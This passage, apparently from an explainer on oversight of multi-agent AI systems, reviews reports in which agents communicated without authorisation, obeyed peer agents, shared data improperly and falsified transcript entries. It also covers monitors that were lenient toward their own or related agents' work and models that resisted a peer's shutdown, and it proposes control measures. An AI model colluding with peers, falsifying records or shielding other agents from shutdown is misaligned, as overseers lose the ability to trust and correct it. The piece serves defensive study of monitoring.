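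Training may explain some of the deference. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to improvised channels. METR adds that agents may have taken requests from peers as instructions. An agent that obeys a peer for this reason is following a learned rule about delegation, and might obey a peer from any group.

OpenAI's review also shows, as Lee's simulation did, that a total count of messages can miss important changes. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, became much more common.

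### AI monitors and their peers

No person can read every message in a large system, so operators use AI monitors. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. METR found that the monitor often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive, but METR found no instance of the monitor lying. Without a second monitor from another developer, it is unclear from these errors whether the monitor was lenient because the agents were related to it.

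Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same action in different settings. Models were more lenient when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one experiment, seeing the change as their own turn made monitors five times as likely to approve a code change in which the model had followed a malicious instruction hidden in its files. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce this leniency.

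The leniency was greatest for bad work. When the model rated code in a fresh conversation, a random correct solution had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a random incorrect one. That chance fell to 92% when the code appeared in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in one response.

A monitor's bias seems to depend much less on whether the same model wrote the code than on the form of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a monitor that the same model had written the code did not by itself produce the bias. A post about the research, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, reports that without cues about authorship, models were hardly more lenient toward their own code than toward other models' code. By contrast, Chae and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to story elements labelled as their own. The label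 may have less effect on code because code can be judged more objectively than a story.

A monitor may be more biased toward agents it has cooperated well with than toward agents from the same model family. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* replicated a finding by Potter and colleagues that models sometimes resist the shutdown of a peer agent, and do so more after a history of good cooperation. The models protected human colleagues from dismissal about as much, so the effect was not specific to AI peers. Protecting a peer from shutdown is different from overlooking its mistakes, but a monitor probably shouldn't work alongside the agents it judges or share their memory.

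Still, a good reason to choose a monitor from another model family is that related models may miss the same mistakes even without favouritism.

The bank can test its monitor by planting known errors in reports and showing each report under a Blue label in some runs and a Green label in others. It should do the same with the names of model families. Some of the errors should be ones the monitor's own model made, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests with other models' work can make a monitor look more reliable than it is in use.

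### What institutions ask of operators

Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families, because a situation that causes an agent to fail may also cause its monitor to fail. Anderson also warns that checks on individual agents can miss what a group does. The same applies to a targeting audit. If each of the bank's five agents shows the 12-point gap over 100 requests from each team, no single agent's z-score reaches the threshold of 3, but their combined z-score is 3.8.

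OpenAI's response concentrates on individual behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company now examines agents' written reasoning much more closely and monitors which tools they access and what they do. These checks could catch an agent that breaks a rule, but an agent that helps Blue slightly more often than Green may not break any. To detect this kind of bias, Lee recommends comparing outcomes across groups, such as agents' trust scores, assignments or resources.

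METR wants independent investigators to establish, after a serious incident, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people and whether different copies of a model colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In METR's own investigation, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so it had to estimate when each agent had read or sent a message. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The bank's software should therefore record the time of every message and action in a log that its agents cannot change.
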